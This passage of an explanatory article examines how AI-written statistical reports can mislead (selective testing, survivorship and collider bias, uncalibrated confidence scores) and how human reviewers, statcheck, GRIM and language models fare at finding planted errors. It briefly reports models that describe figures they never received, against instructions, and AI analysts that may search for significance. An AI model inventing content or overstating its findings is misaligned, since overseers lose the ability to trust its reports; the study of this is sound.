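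Researchers often reply that they had their hypothesis from the start. Daryl Bem, who reported evidence of extrasensory perception in students shown erotic images, said his hypothesis came from earlier experiments. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt this, but pointed out that the theory would have fitted other results too, including students doing significantly worse than chance. They conceded that none of this would matter much with large effects, large samples and precise measurements.

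This argument is hard to settle for human researchers, because nobody can find out what they would have done with other data, but an AI analyst can be tested. The health authority could shuffle the records of who received calls, so that the calls can't have had any effect, have the same system write a report on the shuffled data, and repeat this 100 times. If the system reports a significant effect about 5 times, its choices aren't producing extra false positives. If it does so 50 times, its p-values mean very little. The test requires the data and access to the system, so an overseer with only the document can't run it. The overseer would also need AI analysts' code and logs to find out whether they search for significance in the first place.

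### Reports that nobody forwards

Selection can also happen after the analysis, even if each report describes one test, planned in advance and reported in full. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas for reducing readmissions work. An automated system tests each idea and writes a report on it, but managers see only the reports with a significant result. If each test has 80% power, managers see reports on about 8 of the working ideas and 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so 36% of the reports they see are wrong. If the power is 17%, as in the example above, they see reports on only 1.7 working ideas, and 73% of the reports they see are wrong.

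*The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, says that valid conclusions require knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran, which ones, and how they chose what to report. For automated reports, the count should include analyses in reports that nobody forwarded. There may be many of these reports, since producing another one takes little effort.

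### Patients who drop out of view

The choice of patients can also create an effect before anyone runs a test. Suppose nurses make the follow-up calls a week after discharge. Of 1,000 patients, 50 return to hospital before anyone can call them. The nurses call a random half of the remaining 950. The calls do nothing, so 50 of the 475 patients in each half return later.

| | Return to hospital | Readmission rate |
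|---|---|---|
| Called | 50 of 475 | 10.5% |
| Not called, counting from discharge | 100 of 525 | 19.0% |
| Not called, counting from day 7 | 50 of 475 | 10.5% |

A report that counted from discharge would show an 8.5-point cut even though the calls had no effect. This is survivorship bias, because patients had to get through the first week to join the "called" group. A larger sample would lower the p-value without removing the bias.

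Readmission rates also have a survivorship problem, because patients who die can't be readmitted. Suppose two hospitals each admit 1,000 similar patients, 200 of them frail. Half of the frail patients and a tenth of the others return if they leave hospital alive. At the first hospital, everyone leaves alive and 18% return. At the second, half of the frail patients die before discharge, and 130 of the 900 who leave return, or 14.4%, so the hospital with 100 more deaths has the better readmission rate. Counting death and readmission together reverses the ranking, with 18% at the first hospital and 23% at the second. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* uses such a combined measure and notes that Medicare's own readmission measures don't correct for the problem. In a real example, *Electrolyte abnormalities and clinical outcomes in heart failure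 patients* describes a group of patients with a higher risk of death and a lower rate of readmission. Deaths explained a substantial part of the lower rate, though probably not all of it.

A related error occurs when each of the two conditions being studied makes a person more likely to be included in the data. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives the example of students who look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis in 10,000 patient records, and it assumes that there is none. To put numbers on this, suppose that 1,000 patients have gout, 1,000 have arthritis and 100 have both. Then 10% of patients have arthritis whether or not they have gout. Half of the students look only at the rheumatology clinic, which sees everyone with either disease and 810 people with neither. Among its patients with gout, 10% have arthritis. Among those without gout, 900 of 1,710 (53%) have it,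 because the clinic sees everyone with arthritis but few of the people with neither disease, and this makes gout appear to protect against arthritis.

Epidemiologists call a shared effect of this kind a collider. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* contrasts it with a confounder, which causes bias when analysts don't adjust for it, whereas adjusting for a collider can cause bias. An overseer that always asks for more adjustment will therefore sometimes recommend one that causes bias. For example, calls and feeling ill might each make patients more likely to attend a check-up. Comparing only the patients who attended would then make the calls look better or worse than they are.

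The text often contains clues that the patients were badly chosen. A methods paragraph may mention "patients who completed follow-up", or one table may include 1,000 patients and the next only 900. Selection of results may leave no trace. A system that planned one test for the over-70s can produce the same sentence, with the same p-value, as a system that ran 20 tests and kept the best, and no overseer could tell them apart from the document. An oddly narrow subgroup, a p-value just under 0.05 or an implausibly large effect is a reason to ask questions, but sound studies have these too. The overseer can still object that the report doesn't state how many analyses the system ran, and whoever runs the system can usually get that number from its logs.

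### What "92% confidence" would have to mean

The problem with the clinic report's last line, "Overall confidence in these findings: 92%", is visible in the report itself. A reader can't interpret the number without knowing what event has a 92% chance, how the system arrived at that figure, and how often its earlier claims at that level were right.

It isn't obvious which event the 92% refers to. If each of the other three findings has a 92% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.92³, or 78%. If 92% is the chance that all three are true, each needs a chance of about 97%, also assuming independence. It's also unclear whether "Clinic A's true rate is 18%" means 18% to the nearest percentage point or anywhere from 11% to 25%.

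Several different numbers are called confidence. A 95% confidence interval for Clinic A, based on its own 20 patients and the sampling error of 8 points, runs from about 14% to 46%. The 95% is the share of intervals produced by this method that contain the true value, if its assumptions hold. It isn't the probability that this particular interval does. For that, an analyst needs a posterior probability, which combines the data with an assumption about how clinics vary. The shrinkage model estimates Clinic A's rate at 18% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the probability that the true rate is above the 15% average is about 80%. An overseer can recompute this probability and dispute the assumption, for example by arguing that a heart-failure clinic needs a different average.

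A language model's stated certainty comes from neither kind of calculation and is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, which isn't the same as learning how often people are right when they express it. A stated certainty can still be useful if somebody has compared it with results, but a made-up score has no results to be compared with. For example, if a system rates its data quality at 95, its methods at 90 and its robustness at 91, the average of 92 isn't the probability of any event.

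Another wrong way to get a confidence figure is to subtract the p-value from 1 and claim "97% confidence" that the calls work. Wasserstein and Lazar explicitly reject this, because a p-value isn't the probability that a hypothesis is true. In the example of 100 ideas tested at 17% power, 73% of the significant results were wrong.

### Testing a stated confidence

A source is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often it is right. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) defines this as predictions made with probability p being correct about p of the time. Suppose that statisticians check ten claims that an AI system labelled 90% and find that six hold. If the labels were accurate and the claims independent, the chance of six or fewer would be

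1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) = 0.013,

where the numbers in brackets are the chances of ten, nine, eight and seven correct claims. A calibrated source would do that badly only 1.3% of the time, so the labels are probably too high.

Ten claims can expose only gross overconfidence. Eight correct claims would be weak evidence of it, since a calibrated source gets eight or fewer right 26% of the time. The chance of such a source getting 80 or fewer right out of 100 is only 0.2%. Claims from one report also tend to fail together if they share a faulty dataset, which makes the test overstate the evidence. The statisticians have to pick the claims before anyone knows how they turned out, or the test will have a selection effect of its own.

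### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Researchers have made this comparison on several kinds of task. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models such as GPT-4o-mini estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and requested ranges that were 99% certain to contain the answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models inspect a finished code change and estimate the chance that it solved the problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked 41 questions whose answers were scattered through a folder of synthetic financial documents. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself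 at least an even chance of resolving, then try to resolve them.

| Study | Model | Average stated confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, October 2025 | Small models | 99% | 65% |
| Kaddour and colleagues, February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Sánchez, September 2026 (answers stated at 90 or above) | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 81% |
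| | Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 89% |
| Khaitan and colleagues, November 2026 | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

Overconfidence depends on the task as well as the model. Two models from the GPT-5.6 family were overconfident by 17 points on document questions and by 51 on conjectures. Some of the larger gap may be a selection effect. The model working on conjectures picked problems it thought it was likely to solve, which favours problems where it had overestimated its chances, just as picking significant results favours exaggerated ones. Even so, its forecasts implied about 54 solutions among 87 problems, and it found 9. Sánchez's automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong, so the gaps in that study may be smaller than they look.

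The best models do much better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, and Claude was underconfident on every type of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the scores partly reflect how many answers each model knew.

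Stated confidence that is too high can still help sort good work from bad. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on long research tasks. A correct final answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one about 85% of the time. Halfway through the task, the figure was at most 60%, where chance would give 50%.

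This ability isn't reliable either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. Kaddour and colleagues ran a test closer to what an overseer does, in which models reviewed finished code. The models ranked good changes above bad ones only 51% to 58% of the time. When told to look for bugs first, they gave lower estimates of the chance that the code worked. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for working and faulty code, so it became less overconfident but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered theirs more for faulty code, but that difference could be due to chance.

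Someone with a record of a model's past answers can correct for its overconfidence. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true answers fell outside a model's ranges on questions with known answers, then widened its ranges on new questions accordingly. The "99%" ranges then contained the truth about 99% of the time. The health authority could similarly have statisticians check 50 earlier findings that the same system had labelled at around 92%. If 30 of them held up, a sensible reader would treat "92%" as roughly 60%, with a margin of about 14 points either way. The correction works only while new reports resemble the old ones, so a new model or a different kind of analysis would need a new record.

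## What human reviewers and simple rule-based checks catch

Human reviewers are the obvious standard for judging a model as an overseer, but they miss most of the errors in finished papers. The best evidence comes from medical journals that have sent their own reviewers manuscripts with planted errors. These reviewers checked only the document, as an overseer of the clinic report would.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

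Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in a manuscript about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. They received 203 reviews. On average, the reviewers found 34% of the major errors. The 117 who recommended rejection found 39%, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who wanted to accept the paper found 17%. Two thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

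In the same year Godlee and two colleagues tested whether anonymity helps reviewers find weaknesses. They took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Some reviewers saw the authors' names and others didn't, and some had to sign their reports. On average they commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the names nor requiring signatures significantly changed the number found, although reviewers who didn't see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. One group didn't know it was taking part in a study, and its results weren't significantly different either, so the low scores probably don't come from reviewers making less effort in a test.

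The largest experiment also used *BMJ* reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published trials. They sent the papers one at a time, several months apart, to 607 reviewers. After the first paper, a third of the reviewers attended a full day of training, a third received a package to study at home, and the rest received no training. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers. Schroter and colleagues (2008) used the same reviews in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* to examine which errors people missed.

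| Experiment | Reviews | Planted errors counted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | 34% |
| Godlee | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418 to 522 for each paper | 9 major | 29% |
| Second paper | | 9 major | 30% |
| Third paper | | 9 major | 33% |

The slight rise in errors found across Schroter and colleagues' three papers is partly a selection effect. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its nine major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the later averages come from reviewers who were better at finding errors.

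Training helped reviewers slightly, but the benefit did not last. On the second paper, two to three months after the training, reviewers who had used the home package found 3.14 major errors and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, against 2.13 for untrained reviewers. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the difference was smaller and no longer significant. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that pools health research, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Another later review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined four trials and found no effect on the overall quality of reviews, though their results were inconsistent. It also reports that the *BMJ* reviewers spent a little under two hours per paper, with or without training.

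Language models have since done much better on an extended version of this test, finding 53% to 96% of the planted errors in 2026, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*

People can do better than a detection rate of around 30%. The reviewers were unpaid, the topics were often outside their expertise, and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier research in which reviewers with longer training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. A statistician given a whole afternoon and told to list every error would probably find many more. But most published papers get the kind of checking studied in these experiments.

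### Which errors reviewers miss

In all three of the *BMJ* papers, the error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, where something other than chance decides which patients get the treatment. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper had caught this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors related to a study's context.

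Reviewers found biased randomisation, a design error, more often than any other error. *Statistical reviewing for medical journals* observes that, clinical trials aside, few surveys of statistical errors in published papers looked at design at all, and suggests that design may be harder to assess or that judgements about it are more subjective. The most likely reason reviewers still caught biased randomisation is that people who review trials have learned to look for it. If familiarity matters that much, most reviewers would do worse on misused shrinkage, which many clinicians have never come across.

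Even familiar design errors get published. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* cites a survey of 1,286 trials, 43% of which had at least one design element with a high risk of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients or handled missing outcomes.

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, but extra reviewers help less when some errors are harder to find than others. If each reviewer independently finds 30% of the errors, and every error is equally hard to find, three reviewers together find 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Suppose instead that 70% of reviewers find each of three easy errors and only 10% find each of six hard ones. The average reviewer still finds 30%, but three reviewers together find 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of the easy errors and 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the hard ones, or about 51% overall. The same calculation applies to running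 one model several times, or to running several models that tend to miss the same errors.

The reviewers were better at deciding whether to reject a paper than at listing its errors. On the second *BMJ* paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection even though they had found fewer than a quarter of the major errors, because one or two serious errors are enough to justify rejection. Such reviews can be adequate for a journal that only has to accept or reject a paper, but not for a health authority that wants to correct the clinic report and then use it. Correcting only what the average reviewer found would leave six or seven of nine major errors in place.

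These experiments also don't measure how often human reviewers raise false alarms. Every manuscript contained serious errors, so a reviewer who recommended rejecting everything would have been right each time. A model with higher recall than the *BMJ* reviewers finds more of the planted errors, but it could also raise more mistaken objections.

### Published results that fail when repeated

Psychologists found out how much gets past reviewers by repeating published studies. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports repeats of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original results, 97% were statistically significant, compared with 36% in the repeats, where the average effect was about half as large. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* (Camerer, Dreber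 and colleagues, 2018) reports repeats of 21 experiments with samples about five times as large on average. Thirteen of the repeats (62%) found a significant effect in the same direction as the original, and the average effect was again about half the original.

Results like these are at the core of the replication crisis. All the original papers had passed peer review, several at the most selective journals in science. But a failed replication doesn't prove that the original paper contained a visible flaw, so the reviewers didn't necessarily overlook anything.

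Many replications fail by chance alone. The clinic report's p-value of 0.03 for follow-up calls comes from an estimate 2.17 times its standard error. If the true effect is exactly that large and the authority repeats the study with the same number of patients, the chance that the new estimate exceeds the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance is Φ(2.17 − 1.96), or 58%. The repeat therefore fails 42% of the time even though the original estimate was exactly right. If the true effect is 2 points instead of 4.3, as in the earlier example, the repeat fails 83% of the time. A repeat may also fail because the patients or the setting are different.

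Selective reporting also leads to failed replications. As with the clinic report's subgroups, the paper itself may show no trace of selective reporting, but sometimes there is evidence elsewhere. *Randomly auditing research labs* describes a project that compared 67 recent trials in leading medical journals with their protocols, the plans written in advance. In 58 of them (86%), the published outcomes differed from the planned ones. A reviewer often has to check the protocol to catch this.

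Still, before Camerer and colleagues ran their replications, other researchers bet on which ones would succeed, and their bets predicted the results well. But the bettors may have relied more on how surprising each claim was than on flaws in its analysis.

A successful replication does not prove that a report is sound. If the authority repeated the survivorship-biased comparison of follow-up calls and again counted from discharge, it would find the same false benefit. Repeating an analysis that has a wrong baseline or a badly chosen shrinkage target would also reproduce the error.

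### Errors that arithmetic can find

Some errors are visible in the document because two of its numbers can't both be right. People are bad at spotting these too. For *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of one published heart-failure study. The team and the readers identified 39 between them. On average, readers missed 95.3% of these, and 62% of readers found none. Half of the readers were students, but the median number found by the others was also zero.

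The discrepancies weren't subtle. The study reported that oxygen consumption in the control group went from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres a minute, but gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. It also gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient counts for 0.5%. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure grade of −24.8, on a scale that starts at 1. Many readers later said they had spent the time looking for possible conclusions in the results or comparing the two groups. Only 30% described checking both of the first two tables for discrepancies. Simple programs are well suited to this job because they check the figures without interpreting the results.

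*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) applies the reasoning about impossible percentages to averages. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. A reported mean of 3.47 can't be right, because the nearest possible means are 3.45 and 3.50.

The test gets weaker as samples grow. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so a mean with random decimals fails four times in five. With 50 people, such a mean fails half the time. With 100 or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so none fails.

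Failing the test doesn't prove misconduct, or even that the mean is wrong. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 could have a total of 66, and 66 ÷ 19 rounds to 3.47. The mistake would then be in the stated number of answers. Brown and Heathers searched 260 psychology papers and could apply the test to 71. About half of these had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the papers and received it for 9, all of which had at least one reporting error.

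The program Statcheck does a similar job for p-values. It finds test results written in the standard format that psychologists use, recomputes each p-value from the reported test statistic, and flags mismatches. Suppose the clinic report had contained "z = 1.80, p = 0.03", where z is the estimate divided by its standard error. The correct p-value is 0.07, so this would count as a gross error, meaning one that moves a result across the 0.05 line. The program can raise false alarms when an analyst tested for an effect in only one direction, which halves the p-value. For example, it could flag "z = 1.88, p = 0.03", which is correct for such a test but not for the usual one.

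In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and one in eight had a gross error. Gross errors were more common among results reported as significant, possibly because people check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones.

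How much these mismatches matter is open to dispute. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* discusses a test statistic printed as 1.70 instead of 1.07. The p-value is 0.19 for the printed number and 0.30 for the intended one. Neither is significant, and nothing else in the analysis depends on the slip. The commentary describes such errors as fairly trivial in themselves and treats mistakes in the data and the statistical model, which reviewers seldom have access to, as a greater concern. It adds that odd p-values may be a sign of worse problems elsewhere. It therefore seems sensible for an overseer to use statcheck to pick out reports with several mismatched p-values for a closer look, even if the mismatches themselves are trivial.

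Another mechanical check looks for patterns across many numbers. In a properly randomised trial, the groups' averages for traits such as age and weight should differ by about as much as chance predicts. Groups that are far too different, or far too alike, suggest an error or invented data. The anaesthetist John Carlisle screened 5,087 trials this way. Akst reports in *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed* that about 80 papers raised concern and that more than half of those very probably had errors in key data.

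### The four flaws pass these tests

Statcheck and GRIM compare a report's numbers with one another, and the sentences in the clinic report contain no contradictions for them to find.

- The 84% accuracy is correct, and neither program compares it with the 85% that a constant prediction scores. A programmer could add that comparison, but the program would have to recognise which figure is the accuracy, which is the share of patients readmitted, and whether both describe the same test set. That takes reading, not just arithmetic.
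- The p-value for patients over 70 is also correct. If the report printed the test statistic, 2.17, statcheck would recompute 0.03 and pass it, whether the system had tested one subgroup or 20. As written, the report gives only the p-value, so the program has nothing to recompute and would skip the sentence.
- The "92% confidence" has no stated inputs at all.

Misused shrinkage is a partial exception. A program can't determine whether 15% is the right average for a heart-failure clinic, but it can sometimes detect double shrinkage. Clinic A had 20 patients, so its raw rate must be a multiple of 5%. If a table of supposedly raw rates lists the clinic at 18%, which would be 3.6 patients, somebody has already adjusted the number. The same check would raise a false alarm on the report's own 18%, which is a shrunk estimate and doesn't have to correspond to a whole number of patients. An overseer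 has to understand what each column means to tell the two cases apart.

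## Errors planted in research papers

Unlike GRIM and statcheck, a language model can read a methods section and work out what a column of numbers means. Researchers have tested this ability by giving models finished papers with planted errors, as the *BMJ* did with its reviewers. In experiments published between November 2025 and October 2026, models found between 12% and 99% of the errors. Models improved a great deal in that year, but the experiments also differed in the kinds of error they planted, the instructions they gave the models and what they counted as finding an error.

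In an earlier test, Liu and Shah (2023) put together 13 papers with one deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS* that GPT-4 struggled in that test when asked to review a whole paper and did better when asked specifically to look for errors.

### Comparing reviews of sound and faulty papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested automatic reviewers, programs that use a language model to write a complete peer review. They inserted logical errors into papers and requested reviews without asking the programs to look for errors. If a program detected the faulty reasoning, more of its review should have dealt with the paper's soundness. Dycke and Gurevych measured that share with RoBERTa, a small language model that sorts text into categories, and stated their result in the paper's title, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning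 in Research Papers*.

The test is called counterfactual because it compares a review of the faulty paper with a review of the same paper without the error. Unlike a count of errors caught, this comparison gives no credit to a program that criticizes every paper's sample size, because the criticism appears in both reviews.

The measure can still miss a flaw that the model has found. Suppose a model writes ten sentences about a sound version of the clinic report. Four of them are about soundness, and in one of those four it criticises the sample of 40 clinics as small. In its review of the faulty version, it replaces that criticism with the correct objection that 84% accuracy is worse than the 85% scored by a rule that always gives the same answer. The model has found the flaw, but soundness takes up 40% of both reviews, so the measure doesn't change. If the model had instead added two vague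 sentences about "methodological rigour", the measure would have risen, but the health authority would have learned nothing it could use. Xi and colleagues object that the method can't test whether a model can point to the faulty passage.

### One broken claim in each paper

Xi and colleagues built their own test, FLAWS, to measure this. They used papers accepted in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Accepted papers are less likely to contain serious errors of their own, and a model that reported one of those instead of the planted error would be wrongly marked down. The papers also had to be recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

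Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 wrote the errors. They had to rewrite passages so that one of the paper's main claims no longer held, but they could use any kind of error to do so. An automatic filter then removed trivial and superficial edits to keep the test difficult. The 623 downloaded papers yielded 448 papers with an error by Gemini and 265 with an error by GPT 5, for a total of 713 paper-error pairs.

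Changing "84% accuracy" to "94%" in one place in the clinic report would be a superficial edit. An error that breaks a claim might be a new sentence in the methods paragraph saying that nurses chose which patients to call. The report's numbers would still agree with each other, but they would no longer support the finding about follow-up calls, since nurses may have called the patients who were likely to do well anyway.

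Each tested model listed suspect passages, starting with the most suspicious. It scored a hit if the planted error was in its top three passages or, on a more lenient count, its top ten.

| Model | Found in three guesses | Found in ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

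Half of the planted errors that GPT 5 found were in its fourth to tenth guesses, so it had ranked at least three other passages as more suspicious. A person who checked all ten guesses for each of 100 papers would read 1,000 passages to find 39 planted errors, or about 26 passages per error. With three guesses per paper, the person would read about 16 passages per error but find only 19 errors. Some of the other guesses may also have been right, because some accepted papers probably had real errors of their own.

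Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 63% of the planted errors but came last at finding them with ten guesses. The table leaves out a weaker result from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Xi and colleagues tried first and replaced with Sonnet 4.5 after it often failed to find any errors. Sonnet 4.5's training data ran until March 2025, so it could have seen some of the papers, but its poor score suggests that this didn't help it much.

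### Asking a model to verify

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two downloadable models that can read both text and figures. Both were old when the audit appeared in August 2026 (the Pixtral version dates from November 2024), so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The differences between error types and between prompts are more informative.

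Alharbi made sure the errors could be found. Each one contradicted something else in the paper's text or figures, and Alharbi left that evidence in place. An error counted as found only if the review said both where it was and what was wrong. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. The rate varied greatly by type of error. In each cell of the table, the first number is for reviews of the text alone and the second is for reviews of the text with figures.

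| Planted error | Qwen2.5-VL | Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as calling a result with p = 0.08 significant | 28%, 17% | 67%, 71% |
| Number that contradicts the results, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract and 2.25 times later | 1%, 3% | 36%, 20% |
| Reversed trend, such as accuracy falling in the text and rising in the tables | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The statistical errors were probably the easiest to catch because a model can spot many of them within a single sentence. Anyone who knows the 0.05 convention can see that "significant (p = 0.08)" is odd. To catch a wrong number in the abstract, a model has to compare it with a table many pages later. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that model-written reviews often lack rigour when a paper's problems are subtle and spread across it. Distance can't be the whole explanation,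 though, since Pixtral found a third of the wrong numbers in the text-only papers and none of the reversed trends. A reversed trend may read like an ordinary finding.

This suggests that models may miss the flaw in the clinic report, where no sentence is odd by itself and the 84% accuracy looks poor only when compared with the 15% readmission rate.

Giving the two models the papers' figures lowered their average detection rate for planted errors from about 14% to 10% and raised the marks they gave the papers. Neither model reliably checked a planted error against the figure that contradicted it. When the models had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had never received, although the instructions told them to write "not assessable". An overseer may therefore comment on a chart in the clinic report without having looked at it.

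The models' overall marks were even less useful. On the text-only versions, both models' marks averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 for every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances. Human reviewers' averages for those groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Adding prestigious or obscure author affiliations changed neither the marks nor the share of errors found.

Alharbi then added instructions for the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that references to figures and tables matched their content. Detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%.

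| Model and material | Ordinary prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

One sentence in the prompt nearly doubled the detection rate, and Alharbi recommends making such a prompt the default. But that sentence told the models to look for numbers that didn't match tables and descriptions that didn't match figures, and most of the planted errors were of those kinds. It would do little for an overseer of the clinic report, where the numbers do match. That overseer would need different instructions, such as to compare every accuracy figure with the share of the most common outcome, or to ask how many subgroups the system tested. A manager who has never heard of problems with baselines or subgroups couldn't write those instructions,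 and would have to rely on the model to think of them.

A long list of such checks may also be less effective than a short one. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers judge each criterion less well when judging several at once, and they compare this with GPT-4's trouble finding errors during a general review. One way around this problem is to run the model separately for each check, but every extra run can add mistaken objections. Alharbi used the verification prompt only on papers with planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many more objections it would have produced on sound papers.

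The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Pixtral did several jobs in this experiment. It proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether the reviews had found the errors, including its own reviews. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 58 of them. A judge that is wrong 8% of the time sounds good enough, but when detection is rare, most verdicts are "missed", and a few wrong ones can hide a lot of hits. If the judge was wrong equally often about hits and misses, the real rate under the ordinary prompt was

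0.121 × 0.92 + 0.879 × 0.08 = 0.18,

or 18% instead of 12%. The same calculation raises the rate under the verification prompt from 22% to 27%. The prompt still helps, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.8.

### Flaws in papers from leading journals

Newer models did better in an experiment described in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), published in October. The experiment used 200 articles that had appeared that year in 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, reviewed each article without being told its source. They also reviewed a version with one planted flaw in its methods or statistics, chosen to suit the field. The weakest model found the flaw in 17.0% of the articles and the strongest in 60.5%.

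Hamroun's planted flaws are closer to the four in the clinic report than Alharbi's contradictions are, because a paper can have a methodological flaw even when its numbers all agree. An overseer that catches 60% of these flaws is useful, and does better than the *BMJ* reviewers did on their papers, but one that catches 17% is not useful. An authority that picked a model without testing it could end up with either.

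The models also judged the unaltered articles harshly, recommending major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%). Some of these verdicts may be right, since a paper in *Nature* can still have serious faults. But one model gave such verdicts to 17.5% of the articles and another to all 200, so they disagreed about at least 165 articles, and one of them was wrong each time. A harsh verdict from the second model is uninformative because every article received one.

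### The papers that human reviewers saw

The highest scores come from a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California, which repeated the *BMJ* experiment in October 2026 with 15 language models as reviewers. According to Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, the models reviewed the papers that 607 human reviewers had read for the earlier research, as well as randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, checked each review against a fixed answer key and were not told which model had written it.

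Geekweek Interia reports that the models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, while people found 27%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, reaching 99% on the newer papers. Гоменюк gives the 99% as the model's score for serious errors, so the figure may leave out minor ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored 94% and 86%. The models took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes on average to review a paper, while people took nearly two hours.

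The three original papers contained 42 planted errors, so a score of 96% means that Opus 5.5 typically missed one or two of them. The gap between 96% and 94% amounts to less than one error, which is too little to justify choosing one model over another. The gap between 96% and the human score of 27% is large enough to matter, since the average reviewer missed about 10 of the 14 errors in a paper.

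### Why the rates lie so far apart

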